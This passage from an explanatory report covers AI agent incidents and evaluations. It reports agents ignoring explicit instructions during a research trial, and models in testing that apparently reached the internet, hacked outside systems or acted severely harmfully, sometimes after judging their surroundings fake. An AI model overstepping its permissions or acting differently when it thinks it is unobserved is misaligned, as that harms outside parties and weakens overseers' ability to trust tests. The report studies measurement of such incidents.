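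A later trial went worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then graded the results and rejected both. An accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists five failures:

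- The agents showed poor judgement. They had ideas that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them after trying them on low-quality or artificial data.
- They misjudged their resources, and finished with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach.
- They didn't backtrack. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
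- They ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get feedback and how long the paper could be.

The agents failed while acting, in a setting where failure cost only money. In the security tests, by contrast, models kept working for up to 34 hours. One possible reason is that a model can easily tell whether it has found a flag, but can mistakenly treat a mediocre paper as finished.

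Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own research, and they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them. The team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just stuck with an early idea.

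### Why incidents don't give a rate

An incident report proves that a behaviour can occur outside a designed experiment, but it is much harder to tell from the report how often the behaviour occurs. The first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved six runs out of roughly 141,000 in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In Anthropic's later simulation of a capture-the-flag exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

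Neither figure is the probability that an agent at work will behave this way. The first includes runs in which the exercise probably worked as planned and the model had no reason to leave it. The second comes from a test in which another AI system tried to provoke misconduct. Newer models did better on that test (31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1), but they misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in ordinary use, and without that number nobody can turn either figure into a forecast.

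Jha and colleagues' experiments with everyday errors had a known number of trials, which makes it possible to calculate how often a behavior occurred. But the errors were simulated, and the agents in real incidents faced conditions that nobody had thought to simulate. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

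The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Irregular notified the affected companies in late July, Meta confirmed its case in August, and Google's came out in September, four months after the event. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The cluster of reports that summer therefore doesn't mean that agents had become more reckless. Several of the cases also stem from the same fault in test environments, so they are not independent, much like the cases of Waymo cars driving into the same closed lanes.

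Incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists the Meta case at least twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary according to which no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property. Anyone who counted entries would count this one event as two incidents of different severity.

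Uneventful results attract far less attention. METR (2026) mentioned, at the top of a post on another subject, that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Gemini's three stops appear well below a headline about three hacks. Even the results of planned trials are hard to combine, because *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that almost all published trials lack something essential, such as public logs or a record of when people stepped in.

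In August 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose what happens in evaluations of advanced models. Such a duty would reveal incidents that companies now keep private. Calculating how often these incidents occur would also require disclosure of the runs in which an agent met the same conditions and stopped.
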